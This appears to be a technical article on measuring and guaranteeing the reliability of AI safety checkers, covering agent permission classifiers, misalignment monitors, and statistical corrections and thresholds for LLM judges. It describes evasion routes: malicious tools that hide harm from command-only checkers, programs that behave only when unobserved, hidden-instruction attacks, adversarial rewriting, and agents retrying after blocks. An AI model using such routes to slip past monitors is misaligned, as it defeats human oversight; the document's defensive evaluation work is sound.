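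Auto mode made little difference to the final outcomes. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

### Harm that the command doesn't show

A command can also run a program whose contents the classifier has never seen. Willison imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some "model files" before testing. The download program actually steals the user's data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent this.

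*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar weakness with 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A checker that sees only the request and the command cannot tell the two apart, so making it stricter blocks more of both.

With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the project. A language model reads a report of the changes and decides whether to keep or undo them. Caper reduced the harm rate to 6.9% and blocked 2.0% of the safe twins. In a separate test, the same kind of checker blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it worked without these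 reports.

These figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and another company's model as the agent. They also designed the tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. Still, both systems in the direct comparison used the same models, so the difference comes from the information the checker had. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. A malicious program could also detect the trial run and do nothing harmful until it ends.

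### Misses that nobody reports

OpenAI has a similar checker for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval. The checker reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. These counts show how rarely it interrupts the work. To learn how often it misses a harmful action, someone would have to examine the 713 approved actions, and even that review would not catch harm inside the sandbox.

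Real traffic at OpenAI contains too few dangerous actions to measure misses well, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic ones. The checker caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It also caught 99.3% of hidden-instruction attacks in three categories, but only 90.2% after the researchers added categories such as destructive deletion. Many of the additional misses were actions the checker rated too minor to block, and the researchers often agreed, so the miss rate depends partly on what counts as a violation.

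Attacks that the agent itself resists also reveal little about its checker. The testing company Trajectory Labs tried 720 attacks on Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But Anthropic reports that only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against its latest models with permission checks switched off, so the test could show little about how much protection the classifier added.

OpenAI also monitors its own coding agents for misalignment, meaning signs that they are pursuing something other than what their users want. In March 2026 it said its monitor, based on GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor reads everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and sends the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. It had flagged every case employees reported independently, and others they hadn't reported.

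That result doesn't give a miss rate, because employees report only what they notice, and obvious misbehaviour is probably also easier for the monitor to catch. Failures that both miss go unrecorded. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming, but that could mean either that there was none or that the monitor had missed it.

The direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the actions the checker allowed, but few of these are dangerous. In the earlier calculation for auto mode, only 17 of about 99,500 allowed actions are misses. A reviewer would have to read about 5,900 to find one miss, and nearly 300,000 to find 50. The reviewer would also have to be far more careful than Anthropic's testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

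## How is the true violation rate estimated from an imperfect judge?

Suppose the shop promises that at most 2% of its assistant's replies break Rule 2, and its LLM judge flags 600 of 10,000 replies, or 6%. The shop may still have kept its promise, because some of those flags are false alarms. The judge has probably missed some violations too. If the shop knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true rate from the flagged share.

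### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations that it flags, or 1 minus its false negative rate. Its specificity is the share of compliant replies that it passes, or 1 minus its false positive rate. If $r$ is the true violation rate, the flagged share $f$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = r \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-r)(1-\text{specificity})$$

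Solving for $r$ gives

$$r = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. If the shop's judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, the true violation rate is 0.03/0.82, or about 3.7%, so the shop has broken its promise.

But if the specificity is really 0.95, the estimate falls to 0.01/0.80, or about 1.3%, and the shop has kept it. At 0.94, false alarms alone would explain every flag, and at 0.93 the estimate is negative. Sensitivity matters much less here. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.75 only raises the estimate from 3.7% to 4.2%. This is because sensitivity affects only the few replies that are violations, while specificity affects all the others.

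The raw count is too high when the true rate is below about 17%, where this judge's false alarms and misses cancel out, and too low when the true rate is above that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge that decides whether two peer reviewers made the same criticism. That judge has a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its errors cancel out at a true rate of about 20%. The correction moved raw rates near 20% by less than a percentage point, but it would lower a raw rate of 5% to 2.1%.

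### When the denominator is small

The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is the rate at which the judge flags violations minus the rate at which it flags compliant replies. For the shop's judge it is 0.82, so as the true rate goes from 0% to 100%, the flagged share rises by 82 points, from 3% to 85%. With a $J$ of 0.1, the flagged share would rise by only 10 points, and each point of error in it would become 10 points of error in the estimate. If $J$ is zero, the judge flags violations and compliant replies equally often, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate the true rate.

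*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real ordering assistant for a coffee brand whose automatic gate flagged none of 100 conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. No correction can recover a rate from a gate that never flags anything. The system's LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use the judge's scores and failed a conversation only if the assistant hung or broke a hard-coded check. The shop should therefore apply the correction to the judge's verdicts, not to the number of replies its software blocked.

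In another batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that such a gate undercounts defects by a factor of three to six. Nine problems are too few to support that range, since the confidence interval for the gate's sensitivity is 6% to 55%. Even assuming no false alarms, the factor could be from about 2 to 16.

When violations are very rare, even a good judge's flags are mostly false alarms, as in the auto mode calculation. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searches police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, which make up about one in a thousand reports. The study first narrows the reports to a set in which 78% are real cases and applies the correction only to that set. The corrected count therefore omits any case that the first search missed.

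### How many human labels the shop needs

The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, so both are uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in a confidence interval. They count a correct answer as positive, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. In the terms used here, with $Se$ for sensitivity and $Sp$ for specificity, the variance of the estimate is approximately

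$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_c} + r^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_v}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2},$$

where the judge has checked $n$ replies and people have labelled $m_c$ compliant replies and $m_v$ violations. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples. In their simulations, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals based on raw counts almost never did.

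With 100 labelled compliant replies and 100 labelled violations, the shop's estimate is 3.7% plus or minus 4.0 points, which is too imprecise to show whether the shop kept its promise. Uncertainty about the judge's specificity causes 97% of the variance, so most of the labels should go to compliant replies. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten examples of each kind first, then dividing the rest according to the judge's apparent error rates. For this judge, their rule allocates about 175 labels to compliant replies and 25 to violations.

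The shop doesn't know which replies are violations until someone reads them. Finding 25 violations at a rate of 3.7% means reading about 680 random replies. Taking the violations only from flagged replies would be quicker, but then the judge would appear to catch every violation.

If people have to read replies anyway, the shop could ignore the judge and count the violations in a random sample. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than correcting the judge's estimate. If the true rate is 2% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed 98% for the judge to be worth using. They tested seven judges on people's votes between chatbot answers, and none did better than human labels alone, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark.

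It is better to combine the two. A method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from the human labels and uses the judge to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\hat r = \text{violation rate in the sample} + \lambda\,(\text{flagged share overall} - \text{flagged share in the sample})$$

Suppose people find violations in 3.5% of 200 random replies, and the judge flags 7% of those replies but 6% of all replies, so the sample probably contains slightly too many bad replies. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate becomes 3.5% − 0.5 × (7% − 6%) = 3.0%. The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

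For a true rate of 3.7% and 10,000 judged replies, the variance formulas give these approximate margins:

| How the shop uses 200 labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 compliant replies and 100 violations | ±4.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, 175 compliant replies and 25 violations | ±3.1 points |
| Human labels alone, random replies | ±2.6 points |
| PPI++, random replies | ±2.0 points |

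Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, even with $\lambda$ fixed at 1, PPI++ has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge if the labels are a random sample. They also tested both methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbots, using labels for 10% of the votes. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, partly because the judges were poor.

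The shop may only need to know whether the rate is below 2%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts this limit to the judge's scale. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the shop's judge would flag 0.03 + 0.82 × 0.02 = 4.64% of replies. The method then subtracts a margin so that an assistant that breaks the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 175 compliant replies and 25 violations in the calibration set, the flagged share must be below about 2.5% to pass. Even an assistant with no violations would usually fail, because the judge flags 3% of compliant replies. A person who reads 149 random replies and finds no violation can support the same claim without a judge.

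### When the violation rate changes

Rogan–Gladen is less precise, but it still works with old labels if the violation rate changes and the judge's error rates don't. Suppose the true rate rises from 3.7% to 10%. The judge now flags 11.2% of replies, and the correction gives 10%.

Continuous calibration instead uses labelled examples to estimate the probability that a reply with a given judge score is a violation, then averages these probabilities over the new replies. In a simplified version with only two scores, about 52% of flagged replies and 0.6% of the others were violations at the old rate. Applying these figures to the new replies gives an estimated violation rate of 6.3%, which is much too low. When violations become more common, a larger share of flagged replies are violations, so the old probabilities no longer apply.

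Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared continuous calibration with Rogan–Gladen on 9,999 human votes between chatbot answers. When the calibration labels matched the test data, continuous calibration had a typical error of 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for Rogan–Gladen, and its intervals were one-ninth as wide. Continuous calibration uses the judge's full score and doesn't divide by $J$, which averaged only 0.41. But when the share of positive labels was 30% or 70% in the calibration set and about 51% in the test set, continuous calibration was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points.

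The shop should therefore use continuous calibration or PPI++ if it has labels from a random sample of current replies. Rogan–Gladen is safer with older labels, but only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same. That is doubtful if the violation rate rose because more customers are asking about opened items, since the judge may detect those violations more or less often than the earlier ones.

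### One calibration for two assistants

The judge's error rates can differ between assistants, so they need to be measured separately for each one. Suppose two assistants each break Rule 2 in 2% of replies, but the newer one writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity from 0.97 to 0.95. A correction calibrated on the older assistant would give rates of 2.0% for the older and 4.4% for the newer, and the shop would reject the newer one even though it breaks the rule no more often.

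Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case with real models. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of two judges put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration widened this false deficit to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges' $J$ was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

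Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 13 to 15 points.

Fiedler recommends checking whether $J$ differs between the models before sharing a calibration. This check can rule out sharing but can't show that it is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the differences in $J$ weren't statistically significant, but the shared calibration still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded zero.

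### A correction that went below zero

A judge's error rates can also differ between subjects. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four models recommend films, local businesses and toys. An LLM judge checked whether each recommended item was in the relevant catalogue, and a missing item counts as a violation. Measured against 201 human labels, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of films, 7.5% of businesses and 21.8% of toys.

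The judge's raw violation rates for films ranged from 0.6% to 2.7%. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, the estimates for three of the four models were negative. Ravikumar attributes this to specificity being estimated from only three labels, for titles outside the film catalogue. But Ravikumar counts a title in the catalogue as positive, so in the terms used here those three labels determine sensitivity. Sensitivity affects only the correction's denominator and can't make the estimate negative unless the judge is worse than chance.

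The published figures point to a different cause. They imply that the judge's only mistake on films was one false alarm among the 40 sampled titles that were in the catalogue. The resulting false positive rate of 2.5% is higher than three of the four raw rates, which makes those three estimates negative. Without that false alarm, no estimate would have been negative.

The sample probably also exaggerated the false positive rate. Ravikumar selected titles partly by an earlier verdict on whether they were in the catalogue, and 7% of the labelled films were violations, far more than the raw rates suggest. A sample with too many suspicious titles is likely to contain too many false alarms. *Counting the Uncounted* corrects for a similarly uneven sample by giving less weight to cases that were more likely to be selected. Ravikumar's estimate for films based on the human labels is 1.2%, with an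 interval from 0.6% to 7.2%.

Pooling the labels from all three catalogues would have made the estimates worse, because the pooled false positive rate of about 12% would make all four film estimates negative. The constrained maximum-likelihood fit in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can't produce a negative rate, but it doesn't make up for having so few labels.

### What to measure again after a change

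If the shop changes the judge's model or prompt, it can measure the new error rates without new human labels by running the new judge on the stored calibration set, provided it didn't use those examples to tune the prompt. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a content-moderation system that applies a similar test before launch and releases a violation rate only after the model and prompt have matched human labels within a set tolerance.

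A new assistant requires new labels because the stored ones describe the old assistant's replies. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels for each new model, time period or user group to test whether the old calibration is still right on average. That is enough to catch a large failure, such as a deliberately unhelpful model whose quality the calibrated judge overestimated by 31 points. But even 200 labels are too few to check the shop's 2% promise, because the margin of error would be about 1.6 points either way and a true rate of 3% could easily be mistaken for 2%.

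When the customers change, the shop should check the judge separately on each kind of question, such as opened items and deadlines. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group's flagged share with the judge's error rates for that group, then combining the results. If only the mix of questions has changed, the shop can keep those error rates and update each group's flagged share and size, but it has to label examples of any new kind of question.

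## What statistical guarantee can a checker's verdict carry?

So far the shop has only measured its judge's error rates after the fact. If the judge gives a score and not just a yes or no, the shop can choose in advance the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set the threshold for flagging a reply to keep the rate below that limit. This works with any score, but the judge will catch few violations if its score doesn't separate them well from acceptable replies.

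### Turning a score into a threshold

Suppose the judge gives each reply a suspicion score from 0 to 1, and the shop wants to flag at most 5% of compliant replies. It has the judge score 500 replies that people have labelled compliant. If it sets the threshold at the score that exactly 25 of them exceed, the true false positive rate will be above 5% about half the time, because another 500 replies would give a slightly different threshold. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) describes the same problem for any setting that engineers tune on observed results, since the setting that looks best may look that way only by chance.

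The shop therefore needs a safety margin. If it sets the threshold so that only 16 of the 500 replies exceed it, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, because at a true rate of 5% the chance of seeing 16 or fewer would be only about 3.5%.

This promise contains two numbers. The limit on the false positive rate is $\alpha$, and $\delta$ is the chance that an unlucky calibration set produces a threshold that breaks the limit. If there are too few labels, no threshold can support the promise. Even when a threshold flags a share $\alpha$ of compliant replies, all $n$ replies in the calibration set fall below it with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. That probability must be no larger than $\delta$, which gives

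$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, a 5% limit on false alarms needs at least 59 compliant replies. With exactly 59, the threshold has to be their highest score, so the judge flags only replies that score above all of them. With 93 the shop can use the second-highest score, and with 124 the third-highest. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that rules of this kind are older than language model monitors. They come from Neyman–Pearson classification, which limits one type of error and minimizes the other.

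A weaker guarantee needs fewer labels. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the guarantee above with conformal risk control, which keeps the error rate below the limit on average over all the calibration sets the shop might have drawn. The shop draws only one, so the error rate at its threshold may well exceed the limit.

| Limit on the error rate | Labels needed for an average promise | Labels needed for 95% confidence | Replies to read if the 95% labels must be violations |
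|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 2,950 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | about 150,000 |

The last column concerns misses. The same method can limit the false negative rate, but the calibration set must consist of real violations, and at a base rate of 2% the shop must read about 50 replies to find each one. Anthropic's test of auto mode had 52 real overeager actions, which is too few for a 5% limit. Even a threshold that caught all 52 would support a limit no lower than about 5.6%, and only if they were a random sample of dangerous actions.

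### Why a well-calibrated score isn't enough

Some verifiers (checkers that score an unfinished run) estimate the probability that the run will succeed. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the runs with a score of 30% succeed. Even with well-calibrated scores, stopping every run that scores below 1% can stop more than 1% of the runs that would have succeeded.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy example to show that stopping low-scoring runs can produce a high false positive rate even when the scores are accurate. Suppose that, of 100,000 runs, 99,000 have a 0.5% chance of success and 1,000 have a 50% chance, and each run's score equals its chance of success. The first group contains 495 successful runs and the second 500, so stopping every run in the first group stops about half of all successful runs. The false positive rate is the share of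 successful runs that are stopped, and when success is rare it can be high even if very few of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

Checking at every step makes a false alarm more likely over a run. If each check has a 5% false alarm rate, 20 independent checks would stop a successful run with probability 64%.

The shop can avoid the problem by treating a whole run as one example. It records the highest suspicion score at any step of each successful calibration run, then sets the threshold from these maxima. A run sets off an alarm at some step exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the limit covers the whole run, however long it is.

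### How e-valuator accumulates evidence

A threshold on the worst single step ignores the other steps, although five mildly suspicious steps may be stronger evidence than one very suspicious step. E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, combines all the scores so far by comparing two hypotheses, that the run will succeed and that it will fail. Let $p_1$ be the probability density of a sequence of scores in successful runs and $p_0$ the density in failing runs. The evidence of failure after step $t$ is the ratio

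$$M_t = \frac{p_0(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}{p_1(S_1, \ldots, S_t)}.$$

Suppose a verifier marks each step good or bad. It marks 60% of steps bad in failing runs and 20% in successful ones, independently at each step. A bad mark then multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a good mark by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The evidence starts at 1, and the marks bad, good, bad, bad, bad take it to 3, 1.5, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5.

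In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality (1939), a gambler who starts such a game with 1 unit and can't go into debt has at most an $\alpha$ chance of ever reaching $1/\alpha$. A monitor that stops a run when the evidence reaches 20 will therefore stop at most 5% of successful runs, no matter how often it checks. It would stop the example run at the fifth step.

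Statisticians call evidence with this property an e-process. The density ratio is an e-process, and in failing runs its logarithm grows at least as fast on average as that of any other.

In practice nobody knows the two densities, so e-valuator estimates their ratio from labelled runs. It uses half of the runs to train a simple classifier for each step, which predicts success from the scores so far. If $g_t$ is the predicted probability of success after step $t$ and $\pi$ is the overall success rate, Bayes' rule gives

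$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

When the ratio is estimated, $M_t$ may not be a martingale, so a threshold of $1/\alpha$ no longer guarantees anything. E-valuator instead takes the highest value of $M_t$ in each successful run from the half of the data not used for estimation, and sets the threshold from those maxima. If the ratio is badly estimated, the method catches fewer failing runs, but the guarantee still holds.

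The minimum sample size counts only the successful runs in that second half. Sadhuka and colleagues' experiments divided each limit between the two sources of error, so a limit of 5% became $\alpha = 4.5\%$ and $\delta = 0.5\%$. These values require 116 successful runs, or about 460 labelled runs in all for an agent that succeeds half the time.

### Six datasets and three agents

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three sets of questions about general knowledge, medicine and academic subjects. The agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. The verifier was either Claude Haiku 3.5 or a small model trained to score reasoning steps. A run counted as successful if its final answer was correct.

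They compared e-valuator with four alternatives. Two of them stopped a run when the verifier's score, either raw or recalibrated, fell below the limit. Another set a guaranteed threshold on each run's worst score, and the last applied a version of Ville's threshold to the estimated ratio. E-valuator stayed within its limit on all six datasets, and it caught at least as many failing runs as any other method that did so. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, these were the results with a limit of 40%:

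| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Ville's threshold on the estimated ratio | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Guaranteed threshold on the worst score | 36% | 12% |

A limit of 40% is very loose, and few teams would accept a monitor that stops 31% of good runs. Part of e-valuator's advantage over the last method, the threshold on the worst score, also comes from using more of its allowance for stopping good runs. The threshold stopped far fewer good runs than it was allowed to, perhaps because a verifier that writes its probabilities as text tends to repeat a few round numbers, so many runs tie.

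The verifiers were weak. Given one successful and one failing run, they scored the successful one higher between 59% and 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The guarantee holds even with a verifier this weak, but no threshold lets the verifier catch most failing runs without stopping many successful ones.

Stopping failing runs early saves tokens. On one dataset, e-valuator kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. It loses some accuracy because some of the runs it stops would have succeeded. For comparison, skipping 20% of the problems at random would keep 80% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens. On the MATH dataset, e-valuator kept 86% of the accuracy with 84% of the tokens, which is hardly better than random skipping. The other verifier-based methods needed over 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

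Schirmer and colleagues found that a simpler method, a guaranteed threshold on the worst score, caught about as many wrong solutions to mathematics problems as e-valuator. It raised its alarms about halfway through the solution, while e-valuator's came much later. Comparing delays is slightly unfair because each method's delay counts only the failing runs it caught, so a method that catches extra cases late looks slower. The two teams disagree about the value of accumulating evidence, perhaps because they used different verifiers for mathematics, and one bad score may be enough when the verifier is better.

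The same tests show why e-valuator doesn't rely on Ville's threshold. With the estimated ratio, that threshold exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on solutions by a small Mistral model.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of statistics. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset when they used a classifier trained to detect harm as the text appears, but fewer than 80% in another dataset when they used a general safety classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, which requires no extra computation. At a limit of 30%, the monitors caught about half of the wrong solutions with these probabilities and over 90% with a separate verifier.

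The monitor in *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns its own signal. It searches for human-readable rules that combine simple conditions, such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails", and bets against a run each time one of the rules holds. In a test on software repairs by a small model, the monitor cut token use by 34% but stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of finished runs that were successful rose only slightly, from 18.3% to 21.6%. These figures imply that the monitor stopped only about 30% of the failing runs.

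### Judges that can decline to answer

A threshold can also determine when to trust a verdict. In selective judging, the judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger model or a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a version for LLM judges with a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration set, the chosen confidence threshold $\lambda$ satisfies

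$$\Pr(\text{the judge agrees with people} \mid \text{confidence} \ge \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

To find $\lambda$, the procedure starts with a strict threshold, such as 0.999, and calculates an upper bound on how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration cases above that threshold. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds $\alpha$.

The judge's own probabilities are a poor measure of confidence because they are usually too high. Jung and colleagues instead show the judge a few verdicts by one person, ask for its verdict, and repeat this with examples from four other people. If the judge's verdicts differ across these "simulated annotators", its confidence is low.

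In the cascade, the small model Mistral 7B judges first, GPT-3.5 takes the cases it declines, and GPT-4 takes what remains. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of people's choices between two chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade succeeded while judging 79% of the cases, and the two cheaper models handled 88% of those. With a target of 85%, it judged 63% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, just above the promised 90%.

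The cases that the cascade declined to judge were also harder for people. On average, 82% of human labellers chose the majority answer in those cases, compared with 90% in the cases it judged. This suits the shop, because a person should probably check replies like "you have a month" anyway.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses a simpler calculation. With a 10% limit on errors among accepted verdicts, each accepted verdict in the calibration set adds 0.1 points if it is correct and subtracts 0.9 if it is wrong. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is at least 1 point, so ten accepted verdicts without an error are enough, or 20 with one error. To measure confidence, it has the judge compare the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first gets a low confidence score.

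With SCOPE, the average error among accepted verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% across four judges and three datasets, just under the 10% limit. The share of cases accepted ranged from 25% for the smallest judge on its hardest dataset to 98% for a larger judge on an easier one. Simply accepting verdicts when the judge was at least 90% confident broke the limit in 11 of the 12 combinations. However, SCOPE's guarantee covers only the average across calibration sets. With an average as high as 9.9%, individual sets could easily produce thresholds with error rates above 10%, so a team with one calibration set may prefer the stricter guarantee.

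### When the guarantee itself fails

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested the method of Jung and colleagues on more datasets and with newer judges. They also trained a small network to compute confidence, so that cases where the judge agrees with people rank above cases where it doesn't. The target was 85% agreement, and a valid guarantee should meet it in at least 90% of the 1,000 random splits. The share of splits that met it was:

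| How the judge decides when to answer | AlpacaEval | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever GPT-4 is at least 85% confident | 0% | 0% | 36.1% | 31.8% |
| Calibrated threshold, simulated annotators | 90.8% | 46.9% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Calibrated threshold, trained confidence | 94.8% | 51.6% | 92.7% | 79.2% |

The uncalibrated threshold never met its target on two datasets. The trained confidence helped on every dataset but also fell short of 90% on two, one of them badly.

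Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption that higher confidence means less disagreement with people, which their data sometimes contradict, but this can't fully explain them. For a single judge and a list of thresholds fixed in advance, the procedure can choose a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. If higher confidence doesn't go with higher agreement, the judge should therefore decline more cases, but the guarantee should still hold. The scoring may explain some of the failures, because a threshold with a true agreement just above 85% can score below 85% on a finite test set. Whatever the cause, anyone who relies on such a guarantee should check it on labelled replies that they didn't use for calibration.

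A judge's confidence becomes less reliable when it must pick the best of many answers, because the judge divides its probability among all of them. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) splits the task in two. The judge first makes a shortlist that has a 90% probability of containing the answer people prefer. It then either picks one answer from the shortlist, with a 10% limit on errors, or declines to choose. The combined target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% agreement.

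With ten candidates, the two-stage method met this target in 90% to 97% of random splits, compared with 48% to 79% for single-stage methods. It also declined fewer cases. With the same measure of confidence, the largest judge decided 64% to 72% of cases in two stages and 50% to 58% in one. The combined guarantee also assumes that the shortlist is more likely to contain the favourite when the judge is more confident, which held approximately in the tests. The shop could use the two-stage method to choose among ten drafts of a reply, but Rule 2 has only two possible verdicts, so it doesn't need a shortlist.

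### Guarantees for rare violations

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparisons between answers. With two answers, guessing is right half the time, so 85% agreement is well above chance. But when only 2% of replies break Rule 2, a judge that passes every reply would satisfy a guarantee of 95% agreement without catching any violations.

The shop should therefore set a separate limit on violations among the replies the judge passes. If the limit is 0.5%, people have to read at least 598 passed replies and find no violations to be 95% confident that the limit is met. A person then reads the replies the judge declines, so the shop has to check that there aren't too many to read.

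All these guarantees also apply to averages across replies, so a judge can stay within a 5% error limit and still misread every reply about opened items if such replies are rare. The shop can calibrate each kind of question separately, but then each kind needs its own 59 or 299 labels.

### Agreement with labels

A guarantee that a judge agrees with people is only as reliable as those people's labels. When an item has several labels, Jung and colleagues use the majority verdict. If most labellers accept "a month" for a 30-day deadline, a judge that accepts it counts as correct, even if a customer loses a refund by relying on the reply. Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees are not "absolute correctness certificates".

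The label also determines what the monitor detects. E-valuator's labels record whether the final answer was right. If the shop used E-valuator with the label "the customer received the correct refund", a run that paid the refund before checking identity would count as successful, and the guarantee would protect it from being stopped.

### When new cases differ from the calibration set

The guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. The formal condition, exchangeability, is that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely, so only chance decides which cases are in the calibration set. A new returns policy, a different model behind the assistant or a rush of questions after Christmas can break this condition. The calculation still produces a threshold when that happens, so the shop won't notice the problem unless it labels some new replies.

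A modest difference between calibration and test data may do little harm to the guarantee. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. It still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, though it declined slightly more cases. But both sets of answers came from the same website, with similar users and questions, so the test provides little evidence about how the cascade would perform on a new kind of question.

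Guarantees are harder to give against deliberate attacks, because someone who rewrites a message until the checker passes it is selecting for messages the checker gets wrong. A 1% miss rate on ordinary violations sets no limit on the miss rate for those messages.

### When the monitor changes its own data

The monitor's interventions also change the data. If it stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have succeeded. Chen and colleagues rightly define the label by what would have happened without any intervention, so nobody can observe the label for stopped runs.

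This matters if the shop recalibrates every month on new successful runs collected while the monitor is on. The monitor has already stopped the highest-scoring runs that would have succeeded, so each new threshold is lower. With a 5% limit and no safety margin, the second threshold stops 9.75% of the runs that would have succeeded: the original 5% plus 5% of the remaining 95%. By the tenth threshold, the figure is about 40%, although each month's calculation appears to respect the limit.

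The shop can prevent this by letting a small random share of flagged runs continue and giving them extra weight in the calibration set. Runs that could cause real harm can continue in a copy of the shop's systems where no money moves.

Interventions can also change what the agent does next, as when Claude Code tries another way to do a task after a block. Calibration runs without blocked actions include no such second attempts, so the guarantee covers a run only up to the first block. To get a limit that also covers what happens afterwards, the shop needs calibration runs in which the monitor was already blocking actions.

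## How should several uncertain checks be combined?

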